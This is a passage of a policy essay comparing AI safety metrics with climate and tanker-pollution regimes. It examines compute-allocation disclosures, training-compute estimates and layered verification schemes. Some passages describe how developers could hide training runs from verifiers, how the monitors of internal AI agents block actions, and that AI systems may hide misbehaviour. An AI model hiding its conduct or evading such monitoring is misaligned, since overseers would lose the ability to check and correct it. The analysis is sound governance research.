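Kasirzadeh doubts whether the levels reflect the real risk (validity) and whether different assessors would assign the same level (reliability). Red-teaming depends on the skill of the testers, who may be less inventive than an attacker. The policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. It didn't clearly justify those numbers, and it left out cases in which several models together do what none of them could do alone. The most dangerous error is a false negative, in which a risky model is assigned a low level. A developer could then follow its procedures exactly and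 still take too few precautions.

Her remedy is to tie a company's financial obligations to the accuracy of its classifications. That would encourage careful self-assessment, but someone has to discover a mistake first. For a catastrophic risk, the mistake would be discovered either through an independent test of the same model or when the catastrophe happened.

If each company writes its own procedures, its compliance score also depends on how strict those procedures are. A developer that breaks one of its ten strict rules scores 90%, while a developer that follows its three lax rules scores 100%. A developer can therefore raise its score by relaxing a rule it breaks, just as Russia could easily meet its Kyoto target because the target was weak. A common set of procedures would solve this, provided its drafters know which procedures lower the risk.

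### Estimated probability of catastrophe

The most natural counterpart to the tonne is the probability that a developer's activities will cause a catastrophe. The same unit covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, so regulators could compare the two and direct safety effort where it does the most good.

Other industries already regulate this way. *Risk thresholds* cites the American rule that the chance of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Regulators can add such figures together. For rocket launches, American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them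 with one limit of 100 in a million for all three.

Engineers can estimate these risks because they have long records of how parts fail. AI has few such records, and the existing knowledge is divided. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them.

A wrong estimate would take a long time to detect from experience. Suppose a developer claims that its yearly risk is 0.1% when it is really 5%. The chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe is 99% if the claim is true and 60% if the risk is 5%. After ten such years, an observer who initially considered both figures equally likely should put the odds of the claim being true at only about 5 to 3.

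Companies also have an incentive to report low numbers, and so much of the estimate is judgment that it would be hard to prove them dishonest. *Risk thresholds* suggests that regulators make their own estimates, or that companies split the problem among different assessors. For a biological attack, a different assessor might estimate how much a model helps with each step, from having the idea to obtaining, growing, preparing and releasing the organism. No single assessor could then control the total. But if the attacker must succeed at all five steps and each assessor's probability is a fifth too low, the product is about two-thirds too low, so slight optimism shared by all the assessors can distort the total more than one biased assessor.

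Choosing a baseline is as troublesome as it was for climate targets. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, it makes sense to measure how much a new model adds to the risk. But it is unclear whether the comparison should be with a world without AI or with one that already contains rivals' models. If five developers each compare their model with a world that contains the other four, each can truthfully report an increase near zero, even if the five together have made attacks much easier. *Risk thresholds* warns of a similar effect when the baseline includes models that rivals are expected to release, since each company might then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

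The paper concludes that estimates should inform decisions for now but not determine them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds. For an agreement, the reasoning behind an estimate may be more useful than the number, because an outsider can at least find the weak step in an argument.

### Oil tankers and the virtue of a visible proxy

None of these candidates is nearly as good a measure as the tonne, but an agreement can succeed by measuring something other than the harm itself. The best precedent concerns the oil that tankers used to dump at sea. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) describes how, until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo filled some of its empty tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out others. The captain then pumped the oily water overboard before the next port. About 0.4%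 of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage, clung to the tanks, and the fleet discharged a million tons or more each year. Well-known accidents such as the Exxon Valdez spill put only half as much oil into the sea.

The international convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, addressed the problem in two ways, one of which was to limit the discharge. Near the coast, the discharge could leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, a ship could release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile, and over a whole voyage no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. For a ship that carries 100,000 tons, the voyage limit was less than 7 tons, instead of the 400 tons released before. Mitchell notes that full compliance would have practically ended oil pollution from tankers.

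Like a limit on emissions, these rules applied to the harmful substance itself. But to enforce the 60-litre limit, somebody had to catch the ship on the open sea, and only the country where it was registered could prosecute. Inspectors at oil-loading ports could detect a breach of the limit for the whole voyage, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its washings. Enforcing that limit therefore depended on the countries that sold the oil, which were not necessarily the ones whose beaches it fouled.

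The other rules required tankers to have certain equipment, either separate tanks that held only ballast water or machinery for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Large tankers built after 1982 needed both. Inspectors could check for the equipment in any port, and it was also checked during construction.

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, although the equipment cost more. Separate ballast tanks cost about $5 million per ship and added $1,500 to each voyage, while careful handling could save $17,000 worth of oil. Most shipping states opposed the equipment rules and accepted them largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same years, so Mitchell attributes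 the difference in compliance to their design. The potential saving on oil probably did little to encourage compliance with the discharge limits because it went to the cargo's owner, often an oil company and not the independent owner of the ship.

The equipment also limited the damage from cheating. The National Academies' *Inputs of Petroleum Hydrocarbons into the Oceans Due to Transportation Activities* estimates that in 1999 a crude oil tanker with separate ballast tanks or a double hull released about 0.08 tonnes a year if it kept to the rules, and 38 tonnes if its monitoring system was broken or bypassed. For older ships, the figures are about 8 and 500 tonnes. These are calculations, and even the proportion of ships that complied, between 90% and 99% depending on size, is an assumption. So the discharge itself, which everybody wanted to reduce, remained largely guesswork, while checking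 whether a ship had the right tanks was much easier.

Mitchell gives four reasons why the equipment rules succeeded. They made violations visible, carried credible and severe penalties, used inspections that governments already carried out, and prevented violations instead of just deterring them. An owner decided once, at the shipyard, whether to comply, whereas a captain had to decide again on every voyage.

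Some of this could carry over to AI. Ports could detain ships, so a country that cared about its coast could act without the cooperation of the country where a ship was registered. *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* (Mitchell, 1994) attributes the rules' success partly to this use of differences between countries. A government that cared about AI risk could similarly keep a model off its own market if the developer refused inspection. That would hurt the developer but would not stop it from training the model or using it at home, while a detained tanker could not pollute.

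Other conditions are also missing for AI. Ports had inspected ships long before they began to look for ballast tanks, but few governments have people who know how to inspect an AI developer. A developer can also change a model or its safeguards in an afternoon, whereas a steel tank stays the same between inspections. Most importantly, Mitchell could take for granted that separate tanks removed the cause of the pollution, since oil got into the ballast water because the two shared a tank. Nobody has found a component that makes an AI model safe in the way that a separate tank keeps water clean.

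Equipment worked less well when it relied on the crew to use it honestly. Ships also carry separators that remove oil from engine-room waste water, but crews can pump the water around them. *Oily Water Pollution Prosecutions Continue*, from the law firm Blank Rome, describes the conviction in August 2022 of a ship manager and a chief engineer who had kept false records to hide the practice. The manager's plea agreement called for a $1.1 million fine and four years of probation. The OECD cites a study that put illegal routine discharges at more than eight times the Exxon Valdez spill every year. Most safeguards an AI developer can install today, such as filters on a model's answers, are more like the separator than the tank, because they protect people only as long as somebody keeps them switched on.

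## Can shares of money, staff or compute show a developer's safety effort?

An agreement could count what each developer puts into safety instead of deciding which safeguards work. Companies record their own spending, staff and compute. Shares also seem fairer than totals, since a developer with 500 researchers can spare a tenth of them as easily as one with 5,000. Several such shares are now public, but they were calculated in very different ways, and some would change a lot under another reasonable method.

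### Counting people

In 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the big AI companies how many of their staff worked on safety. They declined to answer, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to work it out. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of the companies' estimated combined staff of 11,000 or more.

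OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but again gave no numbers. The count could be too low because a search of public sources will miss people without public profiles, or too high because Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff" and safety fellows on temporary contracts. Even if it missed half of the safety staff, their share would still be under 7%.

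Anthropic's other objection, that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, is harder to dismiss. It said that a count of 119 safety staff therefore "materially understates" the real number. If 1,000 engineers each spend one day a week on making a product safer, they do the work of 200 full-time safety staff, but a search of job titles would count none of them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that companies track how researchers divide their time as well as how many researchers there are. Time records would include the engineers' day a week. But someone has to classify each hour, and the person filling in the record may know which classification the company would prefer.

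The share can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. A company with 100 safety staff among 1,000 employees halves its share by hiring 1,000 salespeople. A small team can also achieve a great deal. According to the columnist, a dozen or so of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of the work on protein folding that earned the company's chief executive a Nobel Prize.

Staff counts will become less informative because they leave out AI systems, which will do more of the research. About 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little help) were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

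### Counting papers

An older measure is the share of published AI research that concerns safety. Semafor reported that Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory put this share at 2%. Of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, 5% were on safety, compared with 1% for China. The researchers defined safety broadly, so the count included more than work on catastrophes. They counted a paper if experts would consider it highly relevant to safety, which left room for judgment.

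Companies do not publish all their research. OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor in the Georgetown study, which may reflect how little it published more than how careful it was. Semafor noted that large companies had begun to keep their breakthroughs to themselves. If they withhold capability research for commercial reasons but keep publishing safety research, safety's share of their papers rises even if they do no more safety work.

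A falling share can be just as misleading. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a forum post on the companies' publications, found a clear downward trend in safety's share of what Anthropic publishes. Its author suspects that the real share of safety work may not have changed, and that the teams behind products such as the coding tool Claude Code may just be publishing more.

### A third of the budget, a fifth of the compute

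In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Whether a developer meets such a target depends heavily on how it accounts for its chips.

Suppose a developer has a research budget of $10 billion, with $8 billion for compute and $2 billion for staff. If its safety researchers are 20% of the research staff and use 5% of the compute, safety costs $0.4 billion in wages and $0.4 billion in compute, or 8% of the budget. The developer could truthfully report its safety share as 20%, 8% or 5%. Even if it moved all its researchers to safety, it would reach the target of one-third of the budget only if they also used at least a sixth of its compute.

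Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the capital share of their research spending, roughly the part spent on compute rather than people. This share shows how much weight to give a staff count, though it does not measure safety. In the example the capital share is 80%, so a count of researchers covers only a fifth of the developer's research spending.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute in 2023, when it pledged 20% of its compute to a new "Superalignment" team. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was meant to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Within a year, as the columnist in Mint recounts, OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left.

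OpenAI's announcement limited the promise to 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. A company that has 100,000 chips when it makes such a pledge and a million three years later could keep the pledge with 20,000 chips, or 2% of its new total. When Leike left, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised amount. Outsiders could not check either the promise or the complaint because they had no record of how OpenAI used its chips.

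### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) in the week of 13 to 20 July. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), this safety work includes alignment (making a model behave as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents.

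News reports agree on the 6% but not on another figure, 12%. Soni and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* give it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carries out itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research. Ghaffary writes in a Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that 6 to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Soni's version is probably right, and it fits Ghaffary's point that the share varied by type of research. But monitoring is only part of the safety category, and research is only part of Anthropic's computing, so Ghaffary's wording is inexact. Since journalists read one company's figures in three ways, a treaty would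 need to define such figures very precisely.

If 12% of AI-driven research compute went to safety and the overall figure was 6%, AI-driven research can't have used more than about half of all research compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would exceed 6% of all research compute. If it used 30%, research led by people would have put only about 3.4% of its compute into safety. If AI-driven research later grew to 50% and neither kind of research changed its own safety share, the overall figure would rise to 7.7%, and Anthropic would look more careful only because AI was doing more of the research.

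A single week is a small sample, and the company chose it. If the safety teams use a constant number of chips but total research compute rises by half when a large training run begins, their share falls from 6% to 4%. A developer could therefore report a higher share by choosing a quiet week between training runs. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, but publishing figures for every week would remove the doubt.

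According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic called its estimates conservative, noted that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute, and acknowledged that the industry has no standard method. The company also expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down. A developer that puts little effort into safety today might therefore be willing to do more if others did, just as one that refuses to slow down alone does not necessarily intend to free-ride.

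### Disclosures that an auditor checks

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that frontier developers regularly publish how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the figures. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop, wants this as a first step towards what he calls pacing, which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. He has medium confidence in the argument.

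The procedure in Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) begins with a log of every GPU-hour the company uses. The entry for a research job records the job's owner, chip type, time, code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents it started. The entry for a customer's query records the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the exchange is later used in training.

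The company then has to add up hours on different chips. If safety researchers use old chips for 1,000 hours while other researchers use chips three times as fast for 1,000 hours, safety gets half the hours but only a quarter of the computing. Dean and Larsen would convert everything into hours of one standard chip, much as an emissions inventory converts methane into carbon dioxide. Companies would publish the conversion ratios they used.

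AI software and human reviewers next sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its compute stood idle. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the exchange feeds back into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
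| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

A company with these figures could report several different percentages for its safety work. Non-capabilities R&D is 4% of all its compute but about 6% of its R&D compute, the same as Anthropic's published share. If the company adds the misuse classifiers and leaves out idle chips, it can report almost 9%. An agreement would have to fix the denominator, as the climate rules fix the warming potential of methane.

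The next step is to publish a report, perhaps every two weeks, that explains the method, lists discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, estimates the error, and describes, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. Checking a sample takes little work and is fairly effective. If a tenth of the compute labelled as non-capabilities really went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>). If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description.

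Dean and Larsen want the report to go through a channel where false statements are punished. They would first put it in the safety framework that large developers must publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later in something that carries more serious liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards facing that liability to check their own figures more carefully. That seems plausible, since directors already have accounts audited partly to protect themselves.

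Lifland splits the last step, the audit, into checking that the compute the auditor can see matches the claimed allocation and checking that no other compute is hidden elsewhere. The second check depends on knowing how many chips the company has. Dean and Larsen estimate that with extra auditing measures the error could stay at about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat, but nobody has tested the method under those conditions.

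If an error of 6% means 6% of the company's total compute, it is larger than the 4% that the example company spends on non-capabilities research, so an auditor could not confirm that the company did any safety research at all. A limit on capabilities work would be much easier to enforce. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities work takes 20% of compute instead of 66% (the 64% in the table plus the 2% that feeds back into training). An auditor could easily tell those two companies apart, even with an error of 6 percentage points.

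The disclosures are therefore better at showing restraint than safety effort. In the slowed-down example, the share of compute used to serve customers rises to 51%, so most of the compute that capabilities research gives up goes to paying customers rather than safety research. This may make the limit easier for a company to accept. The limit also resembles the approach that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests, which is to leave hard-to-measure work alone and limit what competes with it.

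How much a limit would slow progress is uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software depends on research labour, human or AI, and on the compute available for experiments:

software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>

If labour stayed the same, cutting capabilities compute from 66% to 20% of the total would slow software progress by about 42%. If AI agents did all the research and the cut reduced their number in the same proportion, progress would slow by about 70%. These estimates use exponents from another researcher's model, which could be fairly inaccurate. Still, Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent speed-up. He calculates that AI's own help with the research accounts for less than half of the speed-up, and concludes that this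 favours rules that restrict research compute.

Outsiders can estimate part of how a company divides its compute without the company's help. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use for research and for inference (running finished models). Such estimates could reveal that a company had falsely claimed to have moved most of its chips from research to serving customers. They would do little to separate safety research from capabilities research.

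Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect compute figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. That would protect commercial secrets and let the government see which developers are doing too little, but rival developers could not tell this from the totals when deciding whether to keep up their own effort.

### Where safety work ends

Much research serves both safety and capabilities. Training models on people's judgments of their answers began largely as safety research, but it also did much to make chatbots useful enough to sell. A developer that tests whether its model can break into computers learns about a possible danger, and it can also train the next model on the test.

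Companies and researchers draw the line in different places. Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, which is why it called its 6% conservative. Dean and Larsen are stricter and count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Imagine a developer that divides its research compute like this:

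| Type of research | Share of research compute |
|---|---|
| Helps only safety | 3% |
| Helps mainly safety, and capability a little | 5% |
| Helps both equally | 4% |
| Helps only capability | 88% |

The developer's safety share is 3% under Dean and Larsen's rule. Under Anthropic's rule, it is 8% if only work that mainly helps safety counts, and 12% if everything that helps safety counts. The developer could report any of these figures honestly, because they differ only in what they count as safety. Governments' inventories and climate scientists' models differ by billions of tonnes in their figures for forests for a similar reason.

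Dean and Larsen admit that their line between capabilities and non-capabilities compute is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases. They argue that its exact position matters little as long as nobody can use compute labelled as non-capabilities to make large gains in capability. This is reasonable for an agreement that limits capabilities work, because counting doubtful cases as capabilities closes the easiest way around the limit. The same rule would work poorly in an agreement that rewards safety work, because a project that makes a model both more honest and more useful would get no credit. Under a tight limit, developers might drop such projects first, even though some may be among the most useful for safety.

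A developer could also draw the line so that more of its work counts as safety. Semafor mentions the argument that researchers have to build advanced AI to learn how to protect people from it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a related case for his company as a whole. He thinks good practice spreads to rivals more easily from a leading company, and he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. A company that extended this reasoning could count its whole training budget as a contribution to safety. Amodei does not propose that, and Anthropic's accounting goes in the opposite direction, but a company that decides what counts as safety also benefits from that decision.

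### Hours spent and risk removed

Even with an agreed line, compute is an input, like the delivery firms' spending on brakes. A developer that uses 10% of its compute to repeat a familiar test may remove less risk than one that uses 1% on a single experiment that uncovers a new danger. Chan and colleagues add that safety is harder to measure than capability, because an AI system may hide its misbehaviour, leaving researchers unsure whether it has improved.

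Safety compute can also fall because safety work has improved. In Dean and Larsen's first example, misuse classifiers take 4% of the company's compute. If its engineers ran equally good classifiers on half as many chips, the share would drop to 2% with no loss of protection. An agreement that required 4% would punish the engineers for this improvement or lead the company to keep the less efficient classifiers.

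Classifier costs also rise with the number of queries, so a developer with more customers uses more compute on them without being more careful about each query. Monitoring AI agents inside the company works similarly. Anthropic screened more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or somewhat over 20,000. How much risk that removed depends on what the agents were trying to do and what the monitor let through. Neither the compute used nor the number of blocked actions shows either of these.

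Staff and compute can also replace each other. If AI agents take over some work from safety researchers, the developer's safety compute rises and its safety headcount may fall. An outsider who saw only the compute figure would conclude that safety effort had grown, and one who saw only a lower headcount would conclude that it had shrunk, even though the amount of work was the same. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several measures together for this sort of reason, as Aldy and Pizer do for climate effort.

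### A delay measured against an unseen plan

Some safety effort consists of waiting, which uses no staff or compute. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says he wanted time to improve security and alignment and was not reacting to a particular incident. If progress by January does not satisfy the company, it will wait longer.

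Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. But the size of the sacrifice depends on when training would otherwise have begun, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. Business-as-usual baselines for emissions have the same problem, though governments publish their growth forecasts.

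Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's filing to sell shares, made on 26 October, had already mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its model against theft. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so the blogger believes that the company did move a date. If this was the same delay, though, Anthropic had decided on it at least a month before presenting it as a step towards slowing the industry.

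Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, which is some evidence that investors didn't expect the delay to cost the company much. The evidence is not conclusive, because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, so index funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

A six-week delay in training does not necessarily delay capability by six weeks. Lifland warns that if a developer postpones training runs while its research continues, better methods pile up unused and can produce a sudden jump in capability once training starts. The Associated Press reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even with six idle weeks, a year's progress would be about 77% greater than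 the previous year's.

How long a company holds back a finished model is easier to check. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. An auditor could compare the date on the finished model with its release date, although the company might have needed some of that time for ordinary testing.

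Anthropic has also said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work are exempt, so the promise depends on the same distinction between safety and capabilities work as the 6% figure, and on how the company itself classifies each task.

Regular compute disclosures from before and after a delay would show whether the chips meant for the training run stood idle, went to safety work or moved to other capabilities research. They would not reveal the run's original date. To learn that, an outsider would need the training schedule from before anybody thought of announcing a delay. But if companies came to expect credit for delays, they would have a reason to draw up schedules with early dates they never meant to keep.

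## Can training compute be counted and checked as emissions are?

Outsiders cannot see when a postponed training run would have begun, but a run that goes ahead leaves physical traces. It occupies thousands of chips for months, and somebody has to buy, house, power and cool them. Training compute also comes from a multiplication much like the one behind an emissions inventory:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

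A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves on useful arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

### A 90-day run

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at its peak, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is 35%:

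100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

The number of chips and the time they run correspond to activity data, and utilisation corresponds to the emission factor. Utilisation is less dependable, because it varies with the engineers' skill, as methane leaks vary with maintenance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, notes that developers commonly reach about 50% utilisation in training. At that rate the same chips would do 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, over 40% more.

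The developer can also count from the model's side. A language model reads its training text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Each token costs each parameter one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the model, and about twice as much on the way back, when training works out the adjustments. That makes about six operations:

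training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 45 trillion tokens of text also comes to 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. The two calculations check each other, much as the IPCC's reference approach checks a country's fuel use. But a country's fuel trade also appears in its trading partners' customs records, while the developer holds both the parameter and token counts and usually keeps them secret.

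The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use 10<sup>26</sup>. The run in the example would pass the European threshold on its fourth day and the American one on its 34th. A 2023 federal executive order also used 10<sup>26</sup> until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed an earlier state bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts.

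A developer that passes any of these thresholds takes on duties, such as notifying a regulator or publishing a safety framework, but may still train as large a model as it likes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* favours this modest use, with a threshold that triggers reporting, capability tests and incident monitoring, and calls for a way to update it.

When a compute threshold triggers legal duties, error in an outside estimate matters only near the threshold. An outsider whose estimate is off by 40% will still see that a training run of 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is far above the European threshold. But 40,000 chips running for 90 days would do 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 35% utilisation and 0.93 × 10<sup>26</sup> at 30%, so whether the developer owes duties in California could depend on a utilisation rate that only its engineers know.

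### What outsiders can see

AI chips come from a short supply chain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the most advanced ones. Chip companies publish their revenue, so an analyst can estimate how many chips they sold by dividing revenue by price. A company that earned $30 billion from chips at $30,000 each sold a million, but if discounts for large customers brought the average price down to $25,000, it sold 1.2 million.

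The count also depends on what an analyst calls an AI chip. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped half a million H100s in 2023, and another that it shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs that year. The second figure is larger because it includes other products, but if a treaty limited "AI chips" without defining them, counts could differ by a factor of eight. Adding up the chips' peak speeds would be better than counting them.

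Sales figures show roughly how much compute exists, but much less about where it is. Power use helps locate it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling roughly doubles this, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, more than the average use of 100,000 American homes. The local electricity company could hardly miss that load, but it would be easy to overlook in national statistics because it comes to only 0.3 terawatt-hours over 90 days. Christoph cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than a thousand times as much.

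Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large sites partly from such images. Estimating megawatts from cooling equipment relies on reasonably sound physics, but converting megawatts to FLOP requires knowing which chips are inside. If the site uses the newest generation and those chips do twice as much arithmetic per watt as the analyst assumed, the compute estimate will be half the true figure.

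Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from the tens of thousands of others, and think even factories may be mistaken for them. They expect a search for hidden sites to work, if at all, only for very large ones, with more than about 50,000 chips. They would instead track chips from the factory, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several distant sites. The heat from a known site shows how heavily its chips are being used, but not whether they are training a model, answering customers' queries or forecasting the weather.

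### Six layers of checking

Someone has to inspect chips up close to find out what they are doing. Baker and colleagues assume that developers and cloud companies declare their large clusters and what they ran on them. A verifier, which could be another government or an international agency, must establish that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that no other large clusters exist. A cheat will exploit whichever of these the verifier checks worst. If the chances of detection for the four are 95%, 90%, 90% and 30%, the scheme catches about 30% of careful cheats. Undeclared compute is the main gap in any such scheme, because a verifier can only inspect the chips it knows about.

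The paper describes six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. One relies on features built into chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then make the chip sign a record of everything it runs. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced versions of it, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this technology good enough today for low-sensitivity computations at limited scale.

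Built-in features would give the most direct view of a chip's work, but their security record is poor. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

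**Network taps** would log a random sample of the data passing through the cables between servers, and a trusted computer would compare it with the declared job. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, but to see all the traffic between chips they would have to redesign connecting hardware that is often proprietary or packaged with the chips. The verifier also couldn't read encrypted traffic without the key.

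**Sensors** such as power meters would measure how much the chips worked in total. To check the declarations themselves, the verifier would re-run random pieces of the declared training on a small cluster that both sides trust, and see whether the results roughly match. It would then ask whether the declared work accounts for all the hours the chips were running:

hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

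In the 90-day example, 100,000 chips run for 216 million chip-hours. Suppose the developer declares 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the verifier assumes that competent engineers reach 50% utilisation. At that rate, the declared run would need only 151 million chip-hours. An honest developer could have used the other 65 million because it managed only 35% utilisation, or a developer that reached 50% could have used them for a secret run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Uncertainty about utilisation alone can therefore be enough to hide a model above the American thresholds or to raise a false alarm against an honest developer.

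Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the developer reach the efficiency the verifier assumes, perhaps for a fee, since the developer would save on electricity. They acknowledge that this help would transfer technology, which is a political drawback. The verifier could also compare the chips' power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared job. Converting power directly into FLOP is harder, because energy efficiency varies with the type of arithmetic, the clock speed and the temperature. Meta noticed that its training speed for the Llama 3 model changed by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues expect sensors and taps to suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error.

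The other layers depend on people: **whistleblowers**, **interviews** with staff, and **national intelligence services**. Many people work on large models, and published credits list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 300 people who knew of a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would is 95%. With 20 people it is 18%, and a government that meant to cheat would choose people it thought unlikely to report. AI agents that take over engineering work will also reduce the number of people involved.

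To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues propose that many employees regularly visit an office the verifier controls, so that a visit reveals nothing about the visitor. Interviews might expose inconsistent stories, but they decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Intelligence services can work without anyone's consent, but other countries cannot easily check their reported findings.

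The six layers are not fully independent. For example, taps and sensors both send their data to computers that each side must trust, so a flaw in those computers could weaken both. The researchers interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Only the layers that depend on people could start soon.

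### What exists and what needs years

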